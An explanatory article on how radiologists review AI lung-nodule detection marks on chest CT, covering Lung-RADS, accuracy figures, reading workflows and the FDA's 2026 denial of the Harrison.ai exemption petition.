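# Radiologist Review of AI Lung-Nodule Detection on CT, and How Review Time Limits Its Speed

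## What does a radiologist look for on a chest CT, and what does the software do?

AI lung-nodule detection software marks possible lung nodules on a computed tomography (CT) scan of the chest. A lung nodule is a small rounded spot in the lung, up to 3 cm across, usually harmless but sometimes an early cancer. About 65% of people with early-stage lung cancer survive five years, compared with 10% of those with late-stage disease, according to *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary-care doctors. In ordinary practice a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, decides which of the software's marks are real nodules, looks for anything it missed and signs the report. Unlike a radiologist, the software can process scans around the clock, so the time needed for human review may limit how quickly scans are reported.

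### Slices, nodules and look-alikes

In a CT scanner, an X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors on the opposite side record the X-rays that pass through the body. A computer turns the recordings into cross-sectional images, or slices, and can stack them into a three-dimensional picture, according to NIBIB's *Computed Tomography* (2022), a guide from a US government research institute. Slices are 1 to 10 mm thick, and thin ones are needed to show small nodules. The *UK Lung Cancer RCT Pilot Screening Trial* used 1 mm slices spaced 0.7 mm apart, so neighbouring slices overlapped. At that spacing, a scan of lungs 30 cm from top to bottom would produce about 430 images.

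The radiologist scrolls through this stack. Lung tissue is mostly air and looks nearly black, so a nodule stands out as a paler spot. A blood vessel running at right angles to the slice can look the same. *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier, 2024) describes how an artery beside an airway appears dense and rounded in cross-section. Scrolling usually distinguishes the two, because a vessel continues from slice to slice and branches, while a 6 mm nodule appears on about nine slices in a British scan and then disappears. A scar often looks long or flat from another direction, although a short, thick one can pass for a nodule.

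*Navigating pulmonary nodules* reports that radiologists find real nodules on roughly a quarter of all chest CTs, and that only about 5% of these nodules are cancer. The rest have many causes, including old infections, inhaled dust, benign growths and small lymph nodes inside the lung. Visible fat, or calcium in certain patterns, strongly suggests a benign growth or a healed infection. Fine spikes radiating from the nodule's edge raise the relative risk of cancer more than fivefold. Most small nodules show none of these signs, so radiologists rely heavily on type, size and growth to assess them.

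Radiologists divide nodules into types by density. A solid nodule hides the vessels within it, a ground-glass nodule is a faint haze that leaves them visible, and a part-solid nodule combines a haze with a solid portion. Part-solid nodules carry the highest risk of cancer. Malignant solid nodules grow fastest, doubling in volume in 400 days or fewer on average, against 536 days for part-solid and 669 for ground-glass ones. Bankier notes that radiologists often disagree about a nodule's type, both with one another and with their own earlier readings. This disagreement affects follow-up, because a 10 mm nodule on a first screening scan calls for another scan in three months if it is solid and in twelve months if it is ground-glass.

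### Size, growth and Lung-RADS

A radiologist can measure a nodule's diameter by hand, averaging its long and short axes, or let software outline it in three dimensions and compute its volume. The choice matters because diameter changes proportionally less than volume as a nodule grows. A sphere of diameter *d* has a volume of π*d*³/6, so doubling the volume increases the diameter by only 26%. A 6 mm nodule that doubles in volume grows to about 7.6 mm. *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT* (Snoeckx, Silva and colleagues, 2025) puts the margin by which two readers can differ over an unchanged nodule at 1.7 mm in either direction, so this 1.6 mm increase is within that margin.

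For this reason they prefer volume for solid nodules in their recommendation for the European Society of Thoracic Imaging. Volume measurements also have errors. When patients got off the scanner table and back on for a second scan, the two volumes agreed to within about 12% if the software had outlined the whole nodule, and about 30% if it had not. That experiment had only 20 patients and used older software, so the margin of error with current software is uncertain.

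A radiologist can calculate a nodule's volume doubling time from two volumes and the time between them. For example, a solid nodule that grows from 120 to 170 mm³ in six months has a doubling time of about a year. The European recommendation counts this as substantial growth because the doubling time at six months is below 400 days. The nodule's diameter, however, has increased only from about 6.1 to 6.9 mm, well short of the main American scale's threshold for growth, which is an increase of more than 1.5 mm within a year.

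That scale is Lung-RADS, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes for screening scans. The table combines the rules for a solid nodule on a first scan, from ACR's *Lung-RADS 2022* (2022), with cancer risk estimates from *Navigating pulmonary nodules*.

| Category | Solid nodule on a first scan | Next step | Share of people screened | Risk of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, or clearly benign features | Scan in 12 months | 39% | Under 1% |
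| 2 | Under 6 mm | Scan in 12 months | 45% | Under 1% |
| 3 | 6 to under 8 mm | Scan in 6 months | 9% | 1–2% |
| 4A | 8 to under 15 mm | Scan in 3 months | 4% | 5–15% |
| 4B | 15 mm or more | Further tests or referral | 2% | Over 15% |

New or growing nodules reach higher categories at smaller sizes than other nodules do, and the most suspicious nodule decides the category for the whole scan. Category 0 covers incomplete scans and suspected infections. A radiologist can raise a category 3 or 4 nodule to 4X if it has other worrying features, such as a spiky edge. The 2022 version of the scale was still the latest in February 2026, according to *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* (McCusker, Ellis and colleagues, 2026), an account of Australia's new screening programme.

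*Baseline results from the Norwegian radiology-led lung cancer screening pilot* reports that 843 of 1,005 people fell into categories 1 and 2 of the scale and waited for the next screening round. Most of the people flagged for earlier follow-up or further tests did not have cancer. Doctors diagnosed it in 1 of the 34 people in category 3, 9 of the 80 in category 4A and 12 of the 23 in category 4B.

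Lung-RADS applies only to screening, in which people without symptoms have a low-dose CT because their age and smoking history put them at risk. In the United States that means people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years, and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Many other nodules are found by accident, on scans ordered for a cough, an injury or a suspected blood clot. For these, radiologists commonly follow guidelines from the Fleischner Society, a body of chest-imaging specialists. For example, someone with a 5 mm solid nodule on a screening scan returns for the usual yearly scan, but someone at low risk whose 5 mm solid nodule was found by accident needs no further scan. The Fleischner guidelines don't cover people under 35, people with weakened immune systems or people who have had cancer, whose nodules need individual judgement.

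### From scan to mark

The software first outlines the lungs so that it can discard anything in the ribs, heart or chest wall. A tight outline can cut off nodules that sit against the lung's edge. The system in *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) therefore discards a candidate only if it lies entirely outside the lung.

Next the software proposes candidates, meaning every place that might be a nodule. This step has to include doubtful cases because later steps can only remove candidates. LUNA16, an open competition that tested nodule-detection software on 888 scans, gave entrants a candidate list that covered 1,162 of the 1,186 known nodules. Entrants who relied on that list could not detect the other 24.

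A neural network then scores each candidate on how closely it resembles a nodule. Developers train the network on scans in which the nodule positions are known, and it adjusts itself until its scores fit those examples. It can easily mistake vessels and scars for nodules. *Tri-Reader* (Tushar and Lo, 2026) describes an openly documented system for labelling research scans that uses two detection networks, one of which had extra training on false candidates. When both networks detect the same spot, the system adds it directly to the final list. Many newer networks propose and score candidates in a single pass, but the logic is the same.

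The software then marks the candidates that score above a threshold and does not show the radiologist the others. Suppose a scan contains four real nodules, which the network scores at 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.28, and three harmless structures, which it scores at 0.62, 0.41 and 0.33.

| Threshold | Real nodules marked | False marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 3 |

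No threshold flags all four nodules and nothing else, because the network gives one vessel a higher score than two of the nodules. Only a better network could separate those two nodules from the vessel.

Real detectors show the same trade-off. The one in *Development of a modified 3D region proposal network for lung nodule detection* found 44.5% of the nodules in one test set at an average of one false mark per eight scans, 76.9% at one per scan, and 94.1% at eight per scan. Going from four false marks per scan to eight added only 2.5 percentage points. Someone has to choose a point on this curve, which determines how many false marks a radiologist will have to dismiss.

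Finally, the software displays the marks and measures each candidate. In *Beyond Size and Growth*, it cuts out a 4 cm cube around each candidate, and a second network outlines the nodule inside to get its diameter and volume. Depending on the hospital, the radiologist sees the marks from the start, only after reading the scan without them, or only on scans that the software has not cleared.

### What the accuracy figures count

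Sensitivity is the share of real nodules, or of real cancers, that a reader or a program finds. The same software can have very different sensitivities for nodules and cancers, so a figure means little unless it specifies which was measured. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly calls negative. It can't be calculated from the average number of false marks per scan, because that average doesn't show how the marks are distributed. A detector that averages one false mark per scan could put one on every healthy scan, for a specificity of zero, or ten on every tenth healthy scan and none on the rest, for a specificity of 90%.

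Under the LUNA16 scoring rules, a mark counts as correct if it lies within one nodule radius of the nodule's centre. Marks on findings that the organisers class as irrelevant count neither for nor against the software. A radiologist would still have to look at those marks, so a published false-mark rate can understate the workload.

Sensitivity also depends on which scans are used for testing. At one false mark per scan, Tri-Reader found 80% of the nodules in a Chinese collection, 68% in an American one and 47% in a Portuguese one, where an older detector did slightly better, with 52%. The collections differed in the size of their nodules and in how radiologists had labelled them. A single sensitivity figure in a brochure is therefore a poor guide to how well the software will do in a particular hospital.

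The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are truly positive, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are truly negative. Both depend heavily on how common the disease is. In *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues (2024) use a rate of 0.5%, taken from a large European screening trial. At that rate, 50 of every 10,000 people screened have lung cancer. A test with a sensitivity for cancer of 90% and a specificity of 80% would catch 45 of the 50 cancers but also flag 1,990 people without it, so its positive predictive value would be 2.2%. Its negative predictive value would be 99.94%, compared with 99.5% for calling every scan negative without looking.

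### Finding a nodule and judging it

Detecting a nodule and estimating how likely it is to be cancer are separate tasks. Researchers usually check detection against what experienced radiologists have marked on the same scans. They check cancer estimates against a tissue sample or years of follow-up without a diagnosis. Most nodules are harmless, so even a flawless detector would mark mostly harmless ones. The distinction between the two tasks also matters to regulators.

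Some systems combine detection with an assessment of cancer risk. When Tri-Reader's two detection networks give conflicting results for a candidate, a cancer score helps decide whether it stays on the list. In the Chinese collection, the system missed 15.2% of benign nodules and 5.8% of malignant ones. This bias is sensible for a doctor looking for cancer, but it means that a nodule may be missing from the list partly because the system scored it as less likely to be cancer.

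Most established methods of estimating cancer risk do not use a neural network. Lung-RADS uses only the nodule's appearance and behaviour. The PanCan, or Brock, model is a statistical formula that adds the person's age, sex and family history, the presence of emphysema and the number of nodules. In an international trial that McCusker and colleagues cite, the formula put 3,381 of 4,494 people below a 1.5% risk of cancer, and doctors diagnosed only eight cancers among those 3,381 within two years. Neural networks that use the image alone have since estimated risk better than the Brock model in some studies, but as of mid-2025 Snoeckx and colleagues knew of no guideline that had adopted one.

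## How does a radiologist accept or reject what the software marks?

For each mark, the radiologist looks at the original images to decide whether the spot is a real nodule, then keeps the mark, deletes it or corrects its measurements. The radiologist also has to examine the rest of the chest and search for nodules that the software did not mark. The order of these steps depends on the product and the hospital.

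### From the scanner to the worklist

The scanner sends the finished scan to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores images and displays them on the radiologist's screen. The PACS forwards a copy to the AI software, which runs on a server in the hospital or in the cloud and sends its marks back. Meanwhile the scan joins the worklist, the queue of scans that need a report.

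Ideally the marks arrive before the radiologist opens the scan. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system in a group of US hospitals, although its software measured liver fat on abdominal CT, not lung nodules. The target was to deliver results within 10 minutes of the end of the scan, and the average turnaround was 2.8 minutes. The software analysed 991 scans over 60 days, but only 784 of the results reached the PACS and the reporting software because network connections failed. The server also rejected 1,706 scans before analysis because they did not meet its technical criteria, such as slice thickness.

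Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI needs slices thinner than 3 mm and both lungs in view, according to Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI* (2026), a web copy of the product's US clearance documents. When a scan has no marks, the radiologist therefore needs to know whether the software found nothing, whether it could not process the scan, or whether its results got lost on the way.

### Checking a mark

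After opening the scan, the radiologist reads why the doctor ordered it, calls up any earlier scans and scrolls through the lungs. The controls for dealing with marks are fairly simple. In Siemens Healthineers' *AI-Rad Companion Lung Workflow Job-Aid* (2021), a training guide, the software lists every finding with its diameter, its volume and the lobe of the lung that contains it. Clicking on a finding brings up a short run of slices through it, and the radiologist then has three choices:

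- **Accept** keeps the finding and its measurements.
- **Decline** deletes the finding.
- **Remeasure** keeps the location but discards the measurements, so that the radiologist can measure the nodule again in the PACS.

Every finding is accepted by default, and the radiologist can accept them all with a single button. A mark the radiologist never opens is therefore accepted as if someone had checked it.

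A few slices may not be enough to distinguish a nodule from a vessel, so the radiologist often returns to the full stack or looks from another direction. Fovia's aiCockpit AI Viewer can show the scan from the front or the side (US clearance summary, reproduced in Innolitics, 2025). It can also merge neighbouring slices into one image that keeps only the brightest points. In a merged image, a vessel usually appears as a branching line and a nodule as a dot. If the spot is a nodule, the radiologist checks it for calcium, fat and a spiky edge, and decides whether it is solid, part-solid or ground-glass.

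The radiologist next compares the nodule with earlier scans, and some software does part of this work. InferRead Lung CT.AI, another product in the clearance files that Innolitics (2025) reproduces, pairs each nodule with the same nodule on the previous scan and labels it as increased, decreased, new, disappeared or unchanged. The radiologist can correct a wrong pairing, which would otherwise lead the software to calculate growth from two different nodules or call an old nodule new. In the manufacturer's test on 206 pairs of nodules, the software matched 97.0% overall and 93.8% when the scans were 12 to 24 months apart.

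The radiologist also checks the outline the software used to calculate the nodule's size. The calculated size will be too large if the outline includes part of a neighbouring vessel and too small if it cuts off an edge of the nodule. Fovia's viewer lets the radiologist edit the lengths and volumes directly. With other products, the radiologist measures the nodule by hand.

### Searching where there are no marks

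After dealing with every mark, the radiologist must still look for nodules the software missed. In its manufacturer's test on 300 screening scans, Fujifilm's software had a sensitivity of 78.3%, missing roughly one nodule in five. Some gaps follow from a product's design. AVIEW Lung Nodule CAD is intended only for nodules of 3 to 20 mm, according to the clearance letter in Innolitics (2025). Siemens' syngo.CT Lung CAD has an optional "solid-only" mode that hides suspected part-solid, ground-glass and fully calcified findings (Innolitics, *syngo.CT Lung CAD (Version VD30)*, 2023). This mode reduces false marks, but the radiologist then has to find part-solid nodules, the riskiest type, unaided.

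The radiologist then examines the rest of the scan, including the airways, lymph nodes, heart, large vessels, bones and the top of the abdomen. A nodule detector does not detect other problems, such as an enlarged lymph node or a widened aorta. The radiologist then dictates or types a report that describes the nodules and other findings, gives a Lung-RADS category if the scan was for screening, and recommends the next step. The report becomes final when the radiologist signs it.

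### Second, concurrent and first reading

Hospitals can arrange these steps in three ways.

| Step | Second reader | Concurrent reader | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The radiologist reads the whole scan without marks | The software marks the scan | The software reads the scan |
| 2 | The software shows its marks | The radiologist opens the scan with the marks visible | The software clears the scan or passes it on |
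| 3 | The radiologist returns to the images to accept or dismiss each mark | The radiologist judges the marks, searches for other nodules and examines the rest of the chest | The radiologist reads only the scans that the software has not cleared |
| 4 | The radiologist revises the findings and signs | The radiologist signs | The radiologist signs the reports on those scans |

Second reading takes two passes. The radiologist first searches the scan without seeing the software's marks, so that the search stays independent, and then returns to the images to judge the marks. The marks can add nodules to the radiologist's list, but they don't reduce the work of the first pass. Places that both the radiologist and the software overlooked stay unchecked. Because the software leaves many real nodules unmarked, the absence of a mark is weak evidence against a nodule that the radiologist has already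 found.

This arrangement is unpopular because it requires a second pass. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that second reading detects nodules significantly better than a radiologist alone. But according to the guide, experienced radiologists already detect an acceptable share of nodules and regard the extra step as a "time-thief".

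Developers and researchers proposed concurrent reading to remove one of the two passes. The radiologist judges the marks and searches for other nodules in the same reading. The marks can replace some of the work of finding and measuring nodules, but the radiologist still has to search the whole scan. The US clearance for syngo.CT Lung CAD requires "a full review of the case" after the software has marked it. The clearance calls this use "concurrent first reader", which is confusing because the software does not clear any scans by itself.

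In concurrent reading, the radiologist doesn't first search the scan independently, so nobody can tell afterwards whether they would have found a nodule without the mark. A radiologist who has just dealt with several marks may also search the unmarked areas less carefully. Some products let the user choose when to see the results. V5med Lung AI can show them during the initial review or a later one, according to Innolitics' *V5med Lung AI* (2025).

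First reading requires the least work from the radiologist, who never opens the scans that the software clears, so nobody checks those scans for missed nodules or for disease elsewhere in the chest. Du, Greuter and colleagues (2023) warn in *Pricing and cost-saving potential for deep-learning computer-aided lung nodule detection software* that software trained only on nodules could miss other abnormalities if hospitals used it as a first reader. They suggest that software for clearing scans should be able to recognise a normal chest as a whole. When they wrote, regulators had approved commercial nodule detectors only as second or concurrent readers.

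The steps can differ for software that assesses cancer risk. With RevealAI-Lung, whose clearance documents Innolitics also reproduces, the radiologist finds a nodule while scrolling as usual and then checks the software's risk score for it. The radiologist has no mark to accept or dismiss, and a nodule the radiologist overlooks gets no score.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a 64-year-old man who smokes returns for his yearly low-dose CT, and the radiologist uses the software as a concurrent reader. The software displays four marks and matches them with last year's scan.

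| Mark | Location | Software's diameter now | Diameter a year ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right upper lobe | 7 mm | 5 mm |
| B | Left lower lobe | 8 mm | No nodule recorded |
| C | Right lower lobe | 9 mm | 5 mm |
| D | Left upper lobe | 6 mm | 6 mm |

**Mark A** is a solid spot that looks round from the top, front and side, and no vessel runs into it. Last year's images show a smaller nodule in the same place. Its diameter has grown by 2 mm, more than the Lung-RADS threshold of 1.5 mm, and its volume has increased 2.7-fold, a doubling time of about 250 days. The radiologist accepts the mark. Lung-RADS puts a growing solid nodule under 8 mm in category 4A, which calls for another scan in three months. If the radiologist mistook it for a vessel and found nothing else of concern, the man would wait a year for his next scan. By then, at the same rate of growth, the nodule would be nearly 10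 mm across.

**Mark B** continues into the slices above and below and then branches. Viewed from the front, it is a tube, and last year's images show the same tube. The radiologist rejects it as an artery. Accepting it would add a new 8 mm solid nodule, a category 4B finding, to the report, and the man might have further tests because of a normal blood vessel.

**Mark C** is a real nodule, but it touches a vessel, and the software has included part of the vessel in its outline. The radiologist measures the nodule by hand and finds that it is 5 mm across, as it was a year ago. She keeps the mark and corrects the size, which leaves the nodule in category 2. Without the correction, it would seem to have grown by 4 mm and would go into category 4B. Dismissing the mark because of its faulty measurement would also be a mistake, because the report would omit a real nodule and a future reader who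 relied on it might think the nodule was new.

**Mark D** is dense with calcium throughout and has not changed. The radiologist accepts it as a nodule and describes it as benign, probably the remains of an old infection. An error here would do little harm. A radiologist who overlooked the calcium would still be reassured by the lack of growth, and if the radiologist deleted the mark, the software would probably mark the same spot next year and someone would have to check it again.

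The radiologist then searches the rest of the lungs and finds an unmarked part-solid nodule in the left lower lobe, 10 mm across with a 5 mm solid portion. It was not there last year. The software may have scored it below the threshold or never proposed it as a candidate. Lung-RADS puts this nodule in category 4B, which makes the whole scan 4B, and the man needs further tests or a referral. If the radiologist had stopped after the four marks, the scan would have been category 4A because of mark A. The follow-up scan three months later would have given another chance to find the part-solid nodule, but that scan would have been scheduled only because a different nodule was growing.

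With second reading, the radiologist would have searched the scan for nodules before seeing any marks. With first reading, the software would have passed the scan to a radiologist because of the other findings. But if the part-solid nodule had been the only abnormality, the software would have cleared the scan and no radiologist would have looked at it.

### Two radiologists, one set of marks

In some hospitals, two radiologists review each scan. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, describe the workflow at Beijing Anzhen Hospital and Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital. Before the hospitals introduced AI, a junior radiologist wrote the report, and a senior radiologist reviewed and finalised it before it went to the patient and the treating doctor. The hospitals kept this division of labour, but software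 now detects the nodules, records their number, size and position, and generates report text. Both radiologists can consult its results.

The junior radiologist accepts or dismisses each mark when drafting the report, and the senior radiologist can reverse that decision. This gives some protection against a junior who accepts a vessel as a nodule, but less against a nodule that the software missed, because no mark prompts either radiologist to look there. The senior's review is independent of the software only if the senior searches the images before consulting its results, and the workflow that Liu and colleagues describe does not require this.

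The hospitals assign scans at random from a queue, so difficult cases do not automatically go to the most experienced radiologists. Installation took about a month, and the system needed another three months to run smoothly. Liu and colleagues suggest that radiologists who are new to such software may double-check its output, re-examine findings where they disagree with it, or temporarily return to their old way of working. The study timed only the junior radiologist's draft, and the times differed between the two hospitals.

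### What happens to accepted and dismissed marks

An accepted finding can enter the report in several ways. The most convenient is for the software to send its measurements as structured data, which are labelled values that another program can read. In the liver-fat system that Chatterjee and colleagues built, the radiologist first checks an image with the software's outlines drawn on it, and a dictation command then inserts a template into the report and fills in the numbers. Fovia says one of its lung-nodule products automatically forwards the final results for the report once the radiologist finishes the review, according to Hall (2025), a news article about the product's US clearance.

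Automatic transfer saves typing, but it carries any uncorrected error into the report. InferRead named the correct lobe for 95.7% of the 188 nodules in its manufacturer's test, so an unchecked label could place a nodule in the wrong lobe.

Marks that a radiologist dismisses may not be saved. According to the Siemens training guide, the software deletes declined findings and does not send them to the PACS. If a cancer is later found, the PACS will not show whether the software missed it or the radiologist declined the mark. The hospital also loses an easy way to see how often its radiologists reject marks. A rise in rejections could be an early sign that the software is performing worse, perhaps because of a new scanner.

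Some results can enter the PACS without this check. Siemens Healthineers' *Chest CT Results Configuration Workflow* (2022) describes a setting that sends results there "without prior manual review", using measurements of lung tissue as the example. Anyone who opens such a scan before the radiologist has reported it could mistake the software's results for confirmed ones.

A common standard for recording these decisions is still at an early stage. At a test event in Trieste in 2024, engineers connecting AI tools to hospital systems found that they needed a way to pass on results that a radiologist had assessed, according to slides by Kammerer (2025). IHE, an organisation that sets out how hospital computer systems should exchange data, responded with *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), which it published for trial use that June. Under a brief IHE proposal for such a standard,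 the radiologist would accept or reject each finding, the accepted ones would go into the report, and the PACS would keep the decisions so that the hospital could monitor the software. In a more advanced version, the radiologist's corrections would also go back to the software's developer.

### When the software and the viewer are poorly connected

Many nodule programs run on platforms separate from the PACS, so doctors have to switch between the two, according to *The intersection of artificial intelligence and lung nodule research*, a 2026 review. For each mark, a radiologist may have to find the same slice in two windows, make a decision in one and record it in the other. Some products require an extra comparison even when everything appears in the PACS. ClearRead CT creates a second version of the scan with the vessels suppressed, which the radiologist has to view beside the original.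 Fujifilm's clearance documents contrast this with its own software, which draws boxes directly on the original images and shows a nodule's outline when the cursor moves over the box.

The format of the results also affects the radiologist's work. Radiology Today's *Imaging Informatics* reported in October 2025 that some vendors deliver results as a screenshot or a PDF. The radiologist can read a nodule's diameter in the picture, but the reporting software can't extract it, so the radiologist has to dictate the number. Structured data would avoid this, but not every PACS viewer can display it, according to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, another 2026 review. The choice of viewer can also affect the marks themselves, because syngo.CT Lung CAD has no display of its own and sends a list of locations to another program, which has to draw them.

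A consultation draft of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows* sets standards for British hospitals, the first of which is that AI must fit into existing reporting systems without adding to radiologists' work. Even ten seconds of switching between systems and retyping per mark would add 40 seconds to the review of a scan with four marks, whether or not the marks were correct.

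## Must a radiologist review every scan?

In ordinary American practice, a radiologist reviews every chest CT. No single rule requires this, but several narrower rules are each written for a human reader. Device rules limit the uses for which manufacturers can sell their software. Hospitals, professional bodies and screening programmes set conditions on who reports a scan, and insurers decide what they will pay for. Removing the radiologist would mean changing most of these rules, but the main public dispute of 2026 concerned only the device rules.

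### How the FDA classifies the software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, classifies radiology software by its function and sometimes by the type of image.

| Type of software | What it does | Federal regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of lung nodules on CT | Marks places that may be nodules | 21 CFR 892.2050 |
| Detection on mammograms, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and dental X-rays | Marks places that may be abnormal | 21 CFR 892.2070 |
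| Diagnosis | Scores a suspicious finding that the user has pointed out | 21 CFR 892.2060 |
| Detection and diagnosis | Marks findings and assesses them | 21 CFR 892.2090 |
| Triage | Flags possibly urgent scans so that a doctor reads them sooner | 21 CFR 892.2080 |

All five types are in class II, the middle of the FDA's three classes. Before selling such a product, a manufacturer must normally submit a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), and show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If the FDA agrees, it clears the product. Triage software changes only the order of the queue, so a radiologist still reads every scan in it.

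FDA regulates software that detects nodules on CT under the same regulation as ordinary software for storing and displaying images. Software that detects nodules on chest X-rays falls under a stricter regulation, which requires the manufacturer to show that readers perform better with the product than without it. The CT regulation refers only to technical standards for image files and displays. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, recommends the same kinds of reader study for both, but it is not binding.

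Both the regulation and the guidance include a human reader in their definitions. The CT regulation describes software that processes images "for the purposes of interpretation by a trained practitioner". The guidance describes detection software as directing the attention of a physician or other health professional interpreting the images. Software that cleared scans by itself, as some developers propose for normal mammograms, would not fit either description. Neither text requires the reader to be a radiologist, which is left to each product's label.

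The guidance also explains why labels specify when the marks appear. Their timing, like their shape and number, can change how well a reader performs. A manufacturer that has tested its software only as a second reader therefore has little evidence about how radiologists would perform if they saw the marks from the start.

### What the AVIEW label permits

On 3 December 2025 the FDA cleared version 2.0 of AVIEW Lung Nodule CAD, made by the South Korean company Coreline Soft. The label, in the clearance letter reproduced by Innolitics, permits use "as a second reader after the radiologist has completed their initial read". The label does not mention concurrent reading or first reading. According to the device description, the results can appear after the user's first read, and the user can then select or deselect each mark.

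The label also covers only people without symptoms, which fits screening but excludes a patient scanned because of a cough. It recommends using the software only with Siemens SOMATOM scanners, because most of the validation scans came from them. Those scans were all made without contrast dye.

The clearance process took 229 days but added no new evidence about accuracy. Coreline compared the product with an earlier version and reported that the detection algorithm was the same. The company had changed an icon, the look of the screens and the operating environment, so it ran software and security tests but no clinical study.

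Other nodule detectors have different labels. The label for syngo.CT Lung CAD, for example, permits concurrent reading. A hospital that wants to use concurrent reading has to check each product's label, because FDA clearance alone does not mean that the label permits it.

A label mainly restricts the manufacturer, which may promote the product only for the cleared use. US law generally lets doctors use a legally sold device in other ways. A radiologist who displayed AVIEW's marks from the start would be using it outside the label, which could matter in a negligence case but would not automatically be illegal. The ACR (2026) told the FDA that some labels do not distinguish the doctor who interprets the images from other staff who handle the software, and that this has led to uses that change the product's risks.

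### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology AI from premarket review, the agency's check on software before it goes on sale. In its petition, the company did not ask the FDA to let software work without a radiologist.

Under the proposal, a manufacturer that already had one clearance could have sold further products without a new 510(k) if it met the conditions set out in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. For triage software, the earlier clearance would have had to be for triage software too. For detection, diagnosis and combined products, a clearance for any one of those types would have been enough. The manufacturer would also have needed a plan for monitoring the product after sale, and all existing quality rules would still have applied.

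The proposal would even have made the human reader's role more explicit in the rules. It would have allowed manufacturers to supply exempted products only to sites with a training programme, and required the main users to be able to interpret the images without the software.

The petition listed six FDA product codes, but not the one for nodule detection on CT, so AVIEW and similar products would still have needed clearance even if the FDA had granted it in full. The dispute matters for lung nodules mainly because it forced the FDA to explain how far it trusts radiologists to catch the software's errors.

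Harrison.ai argued that American patients were waiting for tools already in use elsewhere. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It wanted to add capabilities, such as looking for more than 100 findings on one chest X-ray, to cleared products without a separate submission each time.

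### What the radiologists' organisations said

The ACR passed on its members' concerns about the petition without rejecting it outright, and listed ten recommendations in case the FDA granted some version of it. One concern was that a single clearance is weak evidence of a manufacturer's competence with other body parts and types of scan. For example, the ACR thought a company with a cleared detector for chest X-rays should not be able to skip review for a chest CT detector. It also wanted results from exempted products reported to an independent national registry.

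Another objection was that the exemption would leave practices to test new software themselves, which nobody pays them to do. Large hospitals might be able to, but the ACR expected most practices, especially small ones, to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. The exemption would also have ended the public summaries that the FDA publishes with each 510(k), which are the main source of information about these products for people outside the company.

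The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition, arguing that radiology AI can fail silently because a missed finding does not look like a malfunction. It pointed out that good results on mammograms do not carry over to lung nodules, and that software that works in one hospital can do much worse in another. It also considered the systems for monitoring AI after sale too weak to replace a check before it.

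According to the ACR's comments, radiologists who disagree with the software rarely report it to the FDA's database of device problems. Instead, they write their own conclusion in the radiology report. This protects the patient if the radiologist is right, but the FDA does not learn about the disagreement.

### Why the FDA refused

The FDA denied the petition in a letter of 1 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. By law, the petition would have counted as granted if the agency had not responded within 180 days, by around 20 April. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reported that the agency argued both that the exemption was against the public interest and that it had no legal power to grant it.

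Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, gives the agency's reasoning in more detail:

- **Experience does not transfer reliably.** A company that has cleared one product may lack the data, clinical knowledge or test methods for the next. Detection and diagnosis software also need different tests, so the FDA would not treat them as interchangeable.
- **Experienced companies still submit flawed tests.** The FDA looked at every product cleared under one of its codes over several years. It had put all of the submissions on hold at some point, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or results, and many came from companies with an earlier clearance.
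- **Manufacturers would judge their own safety plans.** The petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate the plan for a particular product before sale.
- **Radiologists cannot be relied on to notice a fault.** The petition had said that users would readily detect changes that made a product less safe, by looking at the images or through routine testing.

The last point is the most relevant to human review. The FDA replied that the software's output may contribute to a wrong diagnosis before anyone knows the patient's true condition. It gave the example of a screening mammogram, where a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one.

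The argument applies better to some AI errors on lung nodules than to others. A radiologist can usually tell when the AI has wrongly marked a blood vessel as a nodule, but a wrong cancer-risk score or a missed nodule is much harder to notice.

Harrison.ai drew a different conclusion from the submissions put on hold, arguing that if all of them ran into problems, the FDA's requirements should themselves be re-examined. It favours accepting tests of the software alone instead of expensive reader studies, arguing that clinicians routinely check the software's output. The ACR took a similar view on this point, writing that studies showing that the software improves users' reading might matter less if the rules guaranteed that users could interpret the images unaided.

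Testing the software alone does not seem to be enough, because it would not show whether a radiologist who reads scans well unaided reads them differently with marks on the screen. The FDA instead suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future updates in advance and the FDA reviews them once. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said such plans do not solve the main problem, which is the evidence the FDA requires for software that looks for many findings at once.

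### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA opened a consultation on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other open-ended output. Software that drafts a whole radiology report is closer to the consultation's focus than a conventional nodule detector, which outputs locations and measurements and is not the kind of product the FDA is asking about.

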